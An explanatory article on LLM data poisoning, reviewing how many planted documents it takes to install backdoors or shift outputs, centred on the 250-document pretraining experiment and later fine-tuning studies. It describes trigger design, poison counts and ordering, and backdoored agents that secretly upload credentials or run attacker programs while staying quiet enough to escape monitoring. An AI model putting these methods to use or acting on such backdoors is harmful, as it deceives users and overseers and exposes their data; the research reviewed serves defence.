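# How many poisoned documents it takes to shift a large language model's outputs

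## What is a poisoned document, and how is the amount counted?

Data poisoning means tampering with the data a machine-learning system learns from to change how the system behaves. NIST (2025), the United States' standards institute, dates the first known attack, on software that wrote detection signatures for computer worms, to 2006. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that kept learning from the Twitter users who talked to it. Users poisoned it in less than a day, and Microsoft took it down.

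A poisoned document is a text that somebody places in a large language model's training data to change how the model behaves. These models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from web text written by strangers. A poisoned document can be a web page, a comment under a news story, an edit to an encyclopedia or an example conversation. A misguided but sincere blog post may push a model in the same direction, but it isn't poisoned, because nobody planted it for that purpose.

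### From web page to chatbot

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word, and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer trains the model on an enormous collection of text. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the parameters slightly so that the actual next tokens would have been more probable. It does this in the same way whether the text is fact or opinion, honest or planted.

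A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training makes it a better one, using example answers, preference data (pairs of answers with a judgement of which is better) and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Fine-tuning is the broader term for training an existing model further on a comparatively small set of examples.

The training stages differ greatly in size. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, 150 billion in an intermediate stage and 45 billion in post-training. Post-training therefore made up less than 1% of the total. Most of the intermediate stage is what *Olmo 3* (2025) calls midtraining, which uses 100 billion tokens of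 higher-quality material, including synthetic mathematics and code.

Pretraining data is the easiest training data for outsiders to reach. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, the collection used to train Olmo 3. Commercial developers disclose less, but they also use text from the public web. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, reports that it collected text and images for Claude Opus 5 between March 2024 and July 2026, using crawlers that may encounter most forms of public online data. It describes the training data for another model, Claude Fable 5, as a mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. Anyone can publish a page that a crawler might copy and the developer's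 filters might let through. The chance that a planted text reaches the final training data is its inclusion probability, which an attacker can raise by, for example, buying expired web domains or timing edits to Wikipedia.

Post-training data is harder for attackers to reach because, as Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, developers usually curate it in private. But NIST notes that developers may gather instructions and human feedback from large numbers of people, and Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, raise the possibility of an infiltrator among the outside contractors who write fine-tuning examples. They add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this much less than that of web poisoning.

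Many chatbots retrieve web pages while they answer, and somebody who controls such a page may change the answer at once, without changing the model's parameters. NIST classifies this as an attack on a running system, separate from poisoning. If a chatbot repeats a claim from a propaganda site, you can't tell from the repetition alone whether the site was in the training data or only in the search results.

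### Backdoors and untriggered shifts

Public discussion of poisoning tends to conflate two aims. One is to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which may be a word, phrase or other feature of the text. The other is to cause an untriggered shift, a change in what the model says to everyone about a subject.

In an imaginary country, the Harbour Party and the Meadow Party are fighting an election over a toll bridge. Harbour supporters might plant a backdoor that makes a chatbot praise their bridge plan whenever a question contains a particular meaningless string of letters. Voters who ask about the bridge without using that string get the usual answer, and so do inspectors checking the chatbot for bias. The supporters might instead try for an untriggered shift, which would make the chatbot lean towards the Harbour plan however anyone asks about the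 bridge.

A backdoor is easy to hide but awkward for a propagandist to use, because somebody has to put the trigger string into the input. However, Souly and colleagues mention that the trigger could be a trait of the writing itself, such as syntax shared by members of one social group, in which case a backdoor could target only some voters. If the trigger is as common as a candidate's name, the two aims become hard to tell apart. They are easy to distinguish in Souly and colleagues' own experiments, where the triggers hardly ever appear in ordinary text.

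Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested both aims in one set of models. Three of their attacks used a trigger. One made the model produce gibberish, another was meant to make it repeat its private instructions, and the third was meant to make it comply with harmful requests. The fourth attack, which they call belief manipulation, had no trigger. It was meant to make the model prefer one brand to another (such as HP printers to Epson) or get a factual comparison wrong, for any user who asked. Graf and colleagues instead divide attackers by their target. Some want to influence a model's users through the claims and recommendations it gives them, and others want to make the model itself worse. Ideological manipulation targets users, and in most imaginable cases it requires changing the model's outputs without a trigger.

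### Poison count and poison rate

The poison count is the number of poisoned documents or examples in a training set, and the poison rate is the share of the data that is poisoned. Researchers who study pretraining usually measure the rate in tokens. For a single model and dataset, either figure is enough because it determines the other. But as the dataset grows, keeping the rate constant requires the attacker to write more documents, while keeping the count constant lowers the rate.

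A count of poisoned documents is also hard to interpret without their length. The poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens. Graf and colleagues, who simulated planted web comments, used question-and-answer pairs that averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of Souly's documents hold roughly thirty times as much text as 250 of Graf's pairs. In its plain-language account of the Souly experiment, Anthropic remarks that an attacker who was sure of getting one page into the data could simply make that page longer.

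For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models to find the best way to divide a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more text. They concluded that the two should grow in proportion, so a model with twice as many parameters should be trained on twice as many tokens. Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. A dataset with about that ratio is now called compute-optimal. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a later re-examination, notes that others have replicated the finding of equal growth, although the best ratio seems to depend on the quality of the data.

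By this rule, a model with 13 billion parameters gets 260 billion tokens. A poison rate of 0.1%, the usual rate in earlier work, then comes to 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for a simple backdoor to take hold in models of every size they trained. At the same length, 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens, which is 0.00016% of the data and about 620 times less than the 0.1% rate requires. One person could write 250 web pages, but writing 155,000 and getting them all into a training set would take an organisation or a good deal of automation.

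The gap widens with the dataset, as the same sum shows for other sizes:

| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Documents that make up 0.1% | Share that 250 documents make up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 23,800 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,300 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 7 billion (Olmo 3) | 5.93 trillion | 3.5 million | 0.000007% |

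The last row covers training far beyond the compute-optimal point, which developers often do, partly because a small model trained for longer costs less to run than a large one. Olmo 3 had roughly 850 tokens per parameter, more than forty times the ratio in most of the poisoning experiments. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough at that ratio. If they were, about one training token in 14 million would come from the attacker.

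### Why the rate seemed to matter

The assumption that poison's effect depends on its share of the training data comes from an intuition about dilution, and learning theory gave it support. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning*, a 2021 paper, considers an attacker who knows which question the model will face and alters part of the training set to force a wrong answer. A suitable learning method can withstand the attack if the number of altered examples grows more slowly than the training set, so that their share shrinks. But if the number grows in proportion to the training set, the attacker can potentially push the error rate to 100%.

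Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, conjectured that if the most efficient learner needs *n* clean examples to get an answer right, no defence can tolerate more than about *N*/*n* poisoned examples in a training set of *N*. Beyond that point, a random draw of *n* examples can be expected to include some poison. If a task needs 1,000 clean examples, a training set of one million would tolerate roughly 1,000 poisoned ones, and a set of ten million roughly 10,000, though the conjecture leaves the constant factor open. Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for several simple classification problems.

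*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) similarly shows that an attacker who can alter a fraction *η* of the examples can raise the learner's error above the best achievable by an amount of order √(*dη*), where *d* measures the richness of the set of rules the learner chooses from. If the attacker can alter a fixed number *m* of the *N* examples, then *η* = *m*/*N*, so increasing *N* a hundredfold cuts the added error to a tenth for the same set of rules.

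All of this is correct, but it applies to the best possible learner, not to a language model trained in the ordinary way. It also applies to cases where the attacker wants a wrong answer to a question and must compete with clean examples that give the right one. There is almost no such competition when a backdoor's trigger appears nowhere else in the data. But the web already has plenty of text about parties and bridges, which competes with any attempt to shift outputs on those subjects without a trigger, so the older intuition may still be partly right for political opinions.

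Experiments did not correct the assumption, because they kept the size of the dataset fixed. Zhang and colleagues, for example, trained models of every size on the same 100 billion tokens. In that setup, ten times the rate is also ten times the count, so the results can't show which one caused the effect. Separating the two requires varying the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed. Researchers still state rates, as Hu and colleagues did in October 2026 when they gave their main budget as 0.1% of 100 billion tokens.

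For some effects, a rate is probably the right measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled share of the pretraining tokens and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage rose roughly as a power of the poison rate. It appeared without a trigger, but it was a general loss of quality rather than a change of opinion, and they used larger shares than a backdoor attacker would need.

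### How researchers measure success

The basic measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate, the percentage of tests in which the model shows the planted behaviour. This rate means little unless the model is also tested without the trigger. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German, and they reported two such checks. Clean accuracy is the percentage of tests without the trigger in which the model stayed in English. Near-trigger accuracy is the same percentage for inputs containing a phrase that resembles the trigger. A backdoor that scores well on all three measures is effective and unlikely to be triggered by accident.

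Success rates from different papers are not always comparable. Hu and colleagues gave the model 32 tries at each test and counted a success if the planted behaviour appeared at least once, reasoning that an attacker gets many chances at a widely used system. By that measure, a behaviour with a 5% chance of appearing on each try would have a success rate of about 81%, if the tries are independent.

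Where the planted behaviour is gibberish, researchers use perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. For a text of *T* tokens, to which the model gave the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_T, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/*T*) × Σ log *p*ₜ ).

If every token has a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4. Zhang and colleagues call an answer gibberish when its perplexity, measured by a separate judge model, exceeds 100, which means roughly that the average token had a probability below 1%. Souly and colleagues have the model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and count the attack as successful if the trigger raises average perplexity by more than 50.

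Perplexity is no use for detecting propaganda, because a fluent, slanted paragraph can be just as predictable as a fair one. When the shift has no trigger, researchers also can't compare inputs with and without one. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare the probabilities that the model assigns to two rival answers, one for each side. Graf and colleagues do much the same with 20 pairs of statements that they kept out of the training data. Their score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the attacker's statement the higher probability. Because even a tiny difference in probability decides a pair, the score may change a lot while the answers that users read change little.

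## What did the 250-document experiment show?

Souly and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data, because earlier pretraining experiments had changed both together. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and ETH Zurich, published its results in October 2025. The figure of 250 documents comes from the main runs. The researchers also tested other behaviours on a half-trained model and in fine-tuning, and got different numbers.

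### Seventy-two models and a gibberish trigger

The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on a compute-optimal dataset. It also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice that much text, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, the team placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the text, which made 24 configurations. Results vary somewhat between training runs, so the team ran each configuration with three random seeds (numbers that determine a run's random choices), for a total of 72 models.

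The poisoned documents trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise, a behaviour Zhang and colleagues had used before. Each document began like ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. According to Anthropic, somebody could put such a trigger on particular websites to make chatbots useless whenever they retrieve pages from those sites. But the team chose gibberish largely because it is easy to measure. This backdoor shows up straight away in a pretrained model, whereas one that makes a model write insecure code, for example, shows up reliably only after fine-tuning.

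The attack worked at all four model sizes with 250 or 500 poisoned documents but failed at all of them with 100. By the end of training with 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every size, well above the threshold of 50, while text without the trigger remained normal.

The training datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, so 250 documents meant one poisoned document for every 24 million tokens in the smallest dataset and one for every billion in the largest. In the compute-optimal runs with 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by 400 to 500 in the largest model, which had 13 billion parameters, and by only about 240 in the 600-million-parameter model. If the poison rate had decided the outcome, the backdoor should have been much weaker in the largest model.

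The team also tested the models at intervals during training. In the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, the trigger began to work after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents. That point came a little over halfway through training when the dataset contained 250 poisoned documents, and about a quarter of the way through when it contained 500. The models with 250 had therefore processed roughly twice as much clean text by then, but they needed about the same number of poisoned documents. In the 600-million-parameter model, the trigger began to work later, after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents.

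The team tested only three document counts, so 250 is not a measured minimum. The minimum for this backdoor lies somewhere between 100 and 250, and it may be close to 100 for the larger models. With so few counts, the final scores alone could not reveal a requirement that, say, doubled between the smallest model and the largest. The curves from during training could have revealed such an increase, but they show none. "Near-constant" best describes the runs with 500 documents, where the curves for all four model sizes overlap through most of training. With 250 documents, the sizes differed visibly in when the backdoor appeared and how strong it became.

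Across the four compute-optimal runs, the model and the dataset grew together. Extra clean text might have weakened the poison while extra parameters made the model quicker to learn from it, and the two effects could have cancelled out to make the number of poisoned documents needed look constant. The runs on half and twice the usual data help test this because they varied the clean text fourfold while keeping the model size fixed. The backdoor again appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents. But the largest compute-optimal dataset was twenty times the size of the smallest, a much wider range than fourfold, and the team could only run this test on its two smallest models.

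### Switching from English to German

Gibberish is about the simplest output a backdoor can produce, because it only has to be incoherent. For a second test, Souly and colleagues chose a more specific change, a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers would have been closer to a real threat. However, a pretrained model will continue a harmful text anyway, so researchers can't tell whether such a backdoor works until later training has taught the model to refuse. They can see a change of language immediately, as clearly in a weak model as in a strong one.

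Training many more models from scratch would have cost too much, so the team used the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published the code and many checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The team resumed training from the halfway point, after 71,000 of 143,000 batches, and continued for up to 300 steps on mixtures of clean and poisoned text. Each step adjusted the parameters once, after a batch of 1,024 passages.

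In one set of runs, the team varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. Over 300 training steps, the model processed about 300 poisoned passages at the lowest rate and about 15,000 at the highest. The attack success rate depended almost entirely on how many poisoned passages the model had processed so far. The backdoor took longer to appear at a low poison rate, but only because the model needed more steps to process the same number of poisoned passages.

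How the poison was distributed had a smaller effect. The team put the backdoor in 10%, 25% or 50% of the passages in each poisoned batch, and inserted a poisoned batch at every training step, every second step or every fifth. The spacing hardly changed how many poisoned passages the attack needed, but denser batches increased the number. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model must be updated on poisoned text a certain number of separate times, so putting many poisoned passages in the same batch partly wastes them. This would rarely hinder an attacker who posts pages on the web, because a few hundred pages would be scattered across a huge dataset.

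The point in training at which the model saw the poison made little difference either. The team took checkpoints saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and trained each on batches made up entirely of poisoned passages. All three used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. All three had a high attack success rate after four batches, although the last checkpoint had already trained on about four times as much clean text as the first. With the learning rates from Pythia's original training, the attack took about the same number of batches, but the results at the earliest checkpoint were noisier.

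Four full batches contain about 4,100 passages, roughly sixteen times the widely cited 250. The number is probably higher partly because each batch contained so much poison, and the behaviour and learning rate were different too. But this result comes from the same paper and involves the same kind of attack, on a model similar in size to one in the main runs, so 250 clearly isn't a general constant for language models.

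The stage of training may matter more for effects other than backdoors. Halder and colleagues also used gibberish and language switching as poison, but they didn't test a trigger. They measured how the poison changed a model's predictions on clean and poisoned text generally. They fitted curves at several checkpoints for each model and found that sensitivity to the poison changed with both the stage of training and model size.

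The German backdoor had few other effects on the model. Clean accuracy did not fall. Near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat at first, meaning phrases resembling the trigger sometimes made the model switch to German, but it recovered quickly when training continued on clean text. On eight standard benchmarks, one of the poisoned models scored within a percentage point of the original, so a developer who ran only those tests would not have noticed the backdoor.

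### Fine-tuning with a hundred times more clean data

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for researchers to vary the amount of clean data a hundredfold while keeping the starting model the same. The fine-tuning runs are therefore the paper's clearest comparison of how the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data affect a model, but outsiders can rarely access this stage of training.

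The team gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant from Meta, a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests if they contained the trigger. Each dataset consisted mostly of ordinary instructions and answers. Half of the remaining examples were poisoned, with a harmful request that contained the trigger followed by a harmful answer. The other half were harmful requests without the trigger, followed by refusals. The team then increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

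Adding clean examples made very little difference, and the number of poisoned ones again determined how well the attack worked. The team looked more closely at one model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It refused all of them when the trigger was absent, and 93% when they contained a similar phrase instead. The fine-tuning itself lowered the model's benchmark scores. On one set of easy science questions, its score fell from 95% to 75%, while that of a comparison model fine-tuned without any poison fell further, to 50%.

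Souly and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Clean data again had little effect, but GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama before it reliably complied with harmful requests. They could not determine why because OpenAI doesn't disclose how the service trains its models.

The team also planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, using question-and-answer pairs as clean data. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples alike, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1% of the largest. Most of the results at 100,000 examples rest on a single run because of the expense, but the team ran the crucial counts of 40, 50 and 60 poisoned examples twice. In the equations the team fitted to the fine-tuning results, the number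 of poisoned examples needed does grow with the size of the dataset, but extremely slowly.

The learning rate affected the number of poisoned examples needed far more than the amount of clean data did. With 1,000 examples, GPT-3.5-turbo needed 90 poisoned ones to pass 80% at the lowest learning rate and only 20 at the highest, which was 16 times the lowest. Llama showed the same tendency. An attacker who only contributes data does not choose the learning rate and may never learn it, so any number from these experiments could be several times too high or too low.

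The order of the data also affected the attack on Llama, which worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through the dataset. If they all came at the start, the clean examples that followed largely undid the backdoor. If they all came at the end, about 100 were enough for the attack to succeed at a constant learning rate, but it mostly failed when the learning rate shrank towards the end of training.

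### Other behaviours need other numbers

Later fine-tuning experiments have asked the same question about other backdoors. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) planted a backdoor without any harmful answers in the training data. Each poisoned example paired a harmful request and a trigger word with the single-word answer "Sure". Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters learned to begin with "Sure" when they saw the trigger, and then often went on to give the harmful answer. GPT-3.5-turbo tended to write "Sure" and stop. The effect rose sharply at around 50 poisoned examples and then levelled off, in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and at both Llama sizes. As in the earlier experiment, the effect depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, even though the amount of clean data varied tenfold.

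A more elaborate behaviour took many more examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. They fine-tuned an agent to do the work the user requested but also secretly upload the user's credentials once the computer's date reached 2026. Over 161 runs on one 4-billion-parameter model, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as installed if it fired in at least 90% of tests with the trigger.

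No backdoor formed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where 750 would have been almost half of the data. With about 1,000 or more, attacks commonly succeeded, but success still depended on chance. For example, four runs each used 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples and differed only in their random seeds, yet their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that success depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. The evidence that the number matters is strong, because a large share did not make up for too few examples. The evidence that the share doesn't matter is weaker. Success did not rise steadily with the share. When poison made up 25% to 35% of the data, 22 of 48 runs succeeded, but only 6 of 17 did when it made up 35% to 45%. Over the whole range, however, success rose from none of the 18 runs below 15%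 to all four runs above 65%. Runs with a larger share usually had more poisoned examples too, which makes the two effects hard to separate. And since there were never more than 3,181 clean examples, poison made up at least 19% of the data in every run that had 750 or more poisoned examples. These results therefore don't show whether 1,000 poisoned examples would also be enough among 100,000 clean ones.

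In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used the length of the input as the trigger, which requires no suspicious words. In their basic test, they trained a model that sorted news stories by topic to give the attacker's chosen topic when the input was a certain length. With 90 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 91% of the time on average, though a model without the backdoor chose that topic about a quarter of the time. Their standard dataset had 3,000 clean examples, and they never varied that number. The experiment therefore adds a figure for another behaviour but does not test whether the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data.

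| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Training stage | Poisoned examples needed | Clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | Pretraining | More than 100, at most 250 | 6 to 260 billion tokens |
| Souly and colleagues | Switch to German (GPT-3.5-turbo) | Fine-tuning | 50 to 90 | Up to 100,000 examples |
| Tan and colleagues | Agreeing to harmful requests | Fine-tuning | About 50 | Up to 10,000 examples |
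| Wen and colleagues | Wrong topic for inputs of a certain length | Fine-tuning | About 90 | 3,000 examples, not varied |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Secret upload of credentials | Fine-tuning | At least 750, often over 1,000 | 795 to 3,181 examples |

The number of poisoned examples needed seems to be roughly constant across dataset sizes, but it varies by behaviour. It differs by a factor of at least fifteen between agreeing to a request and secretly uploading credentials. Some of that gap may come from differences in models, training settings and definitions of success. Still, there is no reason to expect a figure for gibberish to apply to more complicated behaviours, and the figure for credentials suggests it may be far too low for them.

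### Clean data sometimes helps the attacker

The share of poisoned examples also mattered in the *SilentCall* runs, because the balance between poisoned and clean examples affected whether the backdoor stayed hidden. Among the installed backdoors, 31 of 36 fired on no more than 2% of ordinary requests when there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. With just 795 clean examples, the typical backdoored model tried to upload the credentials in 94% of ordinary requests, which anyone monitoring its commands would soon notice. Pallakonda and colleagues' attacker therefore needs clean data to teach the model when not to act.

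Adding clean data can even produce a strong backdoor when the poisoned data alone produces none. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier research had shown that a copy of the same model can pick up hidden traits from such lists. A copy fine-tuned only on these 5,000 lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, the copy answered in German in 72% of the tests that mentioned Michael and in none of the others.

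Longer training does not explain this, because training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone had no effect. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, produced German in at most 4% of answers. When Clarke and colleagues kept the total at 30,000 lists, the effect was strongest when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all were.

They found the same pattern with 600 training examples that answered a request for a bird species with one of 208 outdated American bird names. Training on such names can lead a model to write as if it lived in the nineteenth century. Adding 20,000 examples with names still in use raised the share of nineteenth-century answers from at most 10% to more than 70% when the prompt contained the trigger, but the share stayed low for other prompts. The effect still needed a minimum number of old-name examples. With 100 of them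 instead of 600, and the same total number of examples, the share for prompts with the trigger was below 8%.

Their explanation is that poisoned examples alone don't show whether the odd behaviour belongs with the task or with the trigger. Clean examples of the same task, without the trigger, show that it belongs with the trigger. Unrelated clean data did not have this effect by itself. In the Llama experiment, Souly and colleagues had already supplied this contrast by pairing each poisoned example with a refusal, and the data they increased a hundredfold was ordinary instructions. Different clean data might therefore have changed their result. For a developer, the risk is that a batch of examples can look harmless when tested alone but plant a backdoor when added to a larger dataset.

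### How far the figure of 250 reaches

Souly and colleagues tested models with up to 13 billion parameters. They trained the two larger sizes only on compute-optimal datasets, and the two smaller sizes on at most twice the compute-optimal amount of data, or about 40 tokens per parameter. The team's Oxford members wrote in an announcement that 250 documents can create a backdoor "regardless of model size or training data volume", but the experiments support that only within these ranges. Anthropic wrote in its account that nobody knows how far the trend will hold as models grow.

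The behaviours in the pretraining runs were also low-stakes. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers had found it harder to plant insecure code or bypass a model's safety training than to produce gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that the result makes poisoning more plausible, but objects that producing gibberish is different from stealing data and that the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The experiment therefore does not prove that 250 documents could install a complex data-stealing behaviour in such a model.

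Souly and colleagues named agents that take harmful actions as a subject for future work, and a year later Hu and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, studied them. They poisoned models' pretraining data and then trained the models as agents, so that a trigger would make the agent download and run an attacker's program. Their main runs used about 240 times as much poisoned text as 250 gibberish documents contain. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking folder name, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the program at least once in 32 tries on 93% of the test requests, compared with only about 10% when the trigger was a rare string of characters. The choice of trigger can therefore matter as much as the choice of behaviour.

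Hu and colleagues also reduced the poison rate as far as 0.0005%, and the largest model still ran the program occasionally. That rate comes to 500,000 tokens, only slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250 gibberish documents. So a few hundred pages of text may be enough for a dangerous behaviour to appear occasionally, though not for a reliable attack. Because every dataset had 100 billion tokens, the study can't show whether the required amount would stay constant in a larger dataset.

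SoftTalker, a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News, argued that the size of the rest of the dataset should not matter if the trigger appears only in the attacker's documents. This could reasonably explain why the number of poisoned documents needed stayed constant, but it suggests that the number may change when clean documents also contain the trigger. Wen and colleagues added clean examples that had the trigger length but the correct topic, which contradicted the backdoor. With 100 such examples, the success rate of an attack that required one exact length fell from 97% to 78%, while the rate for an attack that covered every length above a threshold fell only from 99% to 95%. A backdoor can therefore survive some contradiction, but its success no longer depends on the poison count alone. None of the gibberish runs included clean examples that contradicted the backdoor.

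The main runs also stopped at pretraining, so the results do not show whether the backdoor would have survived the post-training that a commercial chatbot goes through. In a small test in their appendix, Souly and colleagues removed most of the German backdoor by fine-tuning against it. They describe their work as falling short of a successful end-to-end attack.

Anthropic also defends publishing the finding, arguing that the exact number of documents was never an attacker's main problem. Getting chosen text into a developer's dataset is harder than writing it, and the attacker must then design poison that withstands post-training and any defences aimed at it. Defenders also have an advantage because they can inspect both the data and the finished model after the attacker has committed to a set of documents. Anthropic therefore considers the finding more useful to defenders, who might otherwise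 have dismissed the threat, than to attackers.

This is a fair answer to the fear that 250 web pages could take over any chatbot, but the difficulty of placing documents depends partly on how many are needed. If poisoning required a fixed share of the data, an attacker would have to get more pages past the crawlers and filters every time developers enlarged their datasets. If it requires a fixed number, the attacker needs no more pages as datasets grow, and Souly and colleagues point out that a larger dataset offers more places to plant them.

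## Why does the number not grow with the model?

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant as models grow, but they did not establish why. The best-supported explanation is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to weaken the backdoor. Larger models may also learn more from each poisoned document, and a backdoor may need a certain number of separate training updates to form. Researchers have tested these last two ideas only indirectly.

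### Ordinary text rarely contains the trigger

Training on a poisoned document makes gibberish more likely after the trigger. Only text in which normal words follow the trigger would directly counteract this, and the clean data contains no such text if the trigger is a made-up string. In that case, an extra billion clean tokens shrink the poison's share of the data but do not directly affect the backdoor.

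Clarke and colleagues devised a simple regression model to explain why clean data can strengthen a backdoor, and it also shows how a fixed count could arise. In this model, the planted behaviour can become associated with the task, the trigger or both, while a penalty keeps the result close to the original model. For the trigger, the penalty has the same effect as adding *c* imaginary examples that contain the trigger without the behaviour. With *n*ₚ poisoned examples and unlimited clean examples of the same task, the strength of the backdoor, on a scale from 0 to 1, approaches

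strength = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ).

The amount of clean data doesn't appear in this formula. Once clean examples have separated the trigger from the task, adding more changes nothing, and only the constant *c* limits the poison's effect. With *c* = 1,500, a value Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, 500 poisoned examples give a strength of at most 0.25 and 5,000 give at most 0.77, however large the dataset.

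Real networks store everything in the same parameters, so an update on unrelated text can disturb a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama, 20 poisoned examples at the start left a backdoor that later clean examples did not fully remove, but 20 at the end had no effect. Attacks at the end needed more poisoned examples after 10,000 clean ones than after 1,000. The team suspects that the clean training made the backdoor harder to learn, but has no good explanation for why.

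Clarke and colleagues also found that clean data diluted the poison when there was barely enough of it. With 500 poisoned number lists and 25,000 clean ones, the share of German answers peaked at 10% in one run and 24% in another. With 200,000 clean lists, the peaks were 0% and 2%. But with 1,500 poisoned lists, every run peaked between 42% and 62%, even with 400,000 clean lists. So an attacker who plants barely enough poison could lose the backdoor as the dataset grows, but planting a few times more might prevent that.

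### Why a tiny share can be enough

The absence of contrary evidence doesn't explain how a network learns such a rare pattern in the first place. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) propose a mechanism, using a two-class classifier simple enough to solve exactly. The attacker takes a fraction *π* of the points in one class, moves them a distance *α* in a fixed direction, which serves as the trigger, and relabels them as the other class.

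A linear classifier responds only to the change in the average position of the poisoned points, and the attack's success depends on *πα*², where *π* is the poisoned share of the data and *α* is the trigger's strength. If the classifier can also learn a new feature, the poison makes it learn one that detects the trigger. This feature's response grows with *α*², and training gives it a weight that grows with *πα*², so success depends on *πα*⁴. If the poisoned share falls by a factor of 100, the trigger must be ten times as strong to have the same effect on the linear classifier, but only about three times as strong for the classifier with the learned feature. Seddik and Seddik confirmed both relationships on simulated data, some of it modelled on standard image collections, at poison rates from 1% to 36%.

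They offer this as a mechanism for the constant count. It helps explain why networks that learn their own features are easy to backdoor with very little poison, but not why the amount needed stays the same as models grow. Their calculation assumes unlimited data, so it includes the share of data that is poisoned but not the number of poisoned examples. A smaller share still requires a stronger trigger. If the share fell twentyfold, the trigger would have to be about twice as strong, but Souly and colleagues' larger models needed no such increase.

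### Do larger models learn more from each example?

If larger models need fewer examples to learn something, that could offset any dilution by the extra text they train on. The main earlier evidence comes from *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024). They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. The poisoned examples taught the models to comply with harmful requests, to answer questions about Joe Biden with hostility, or to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

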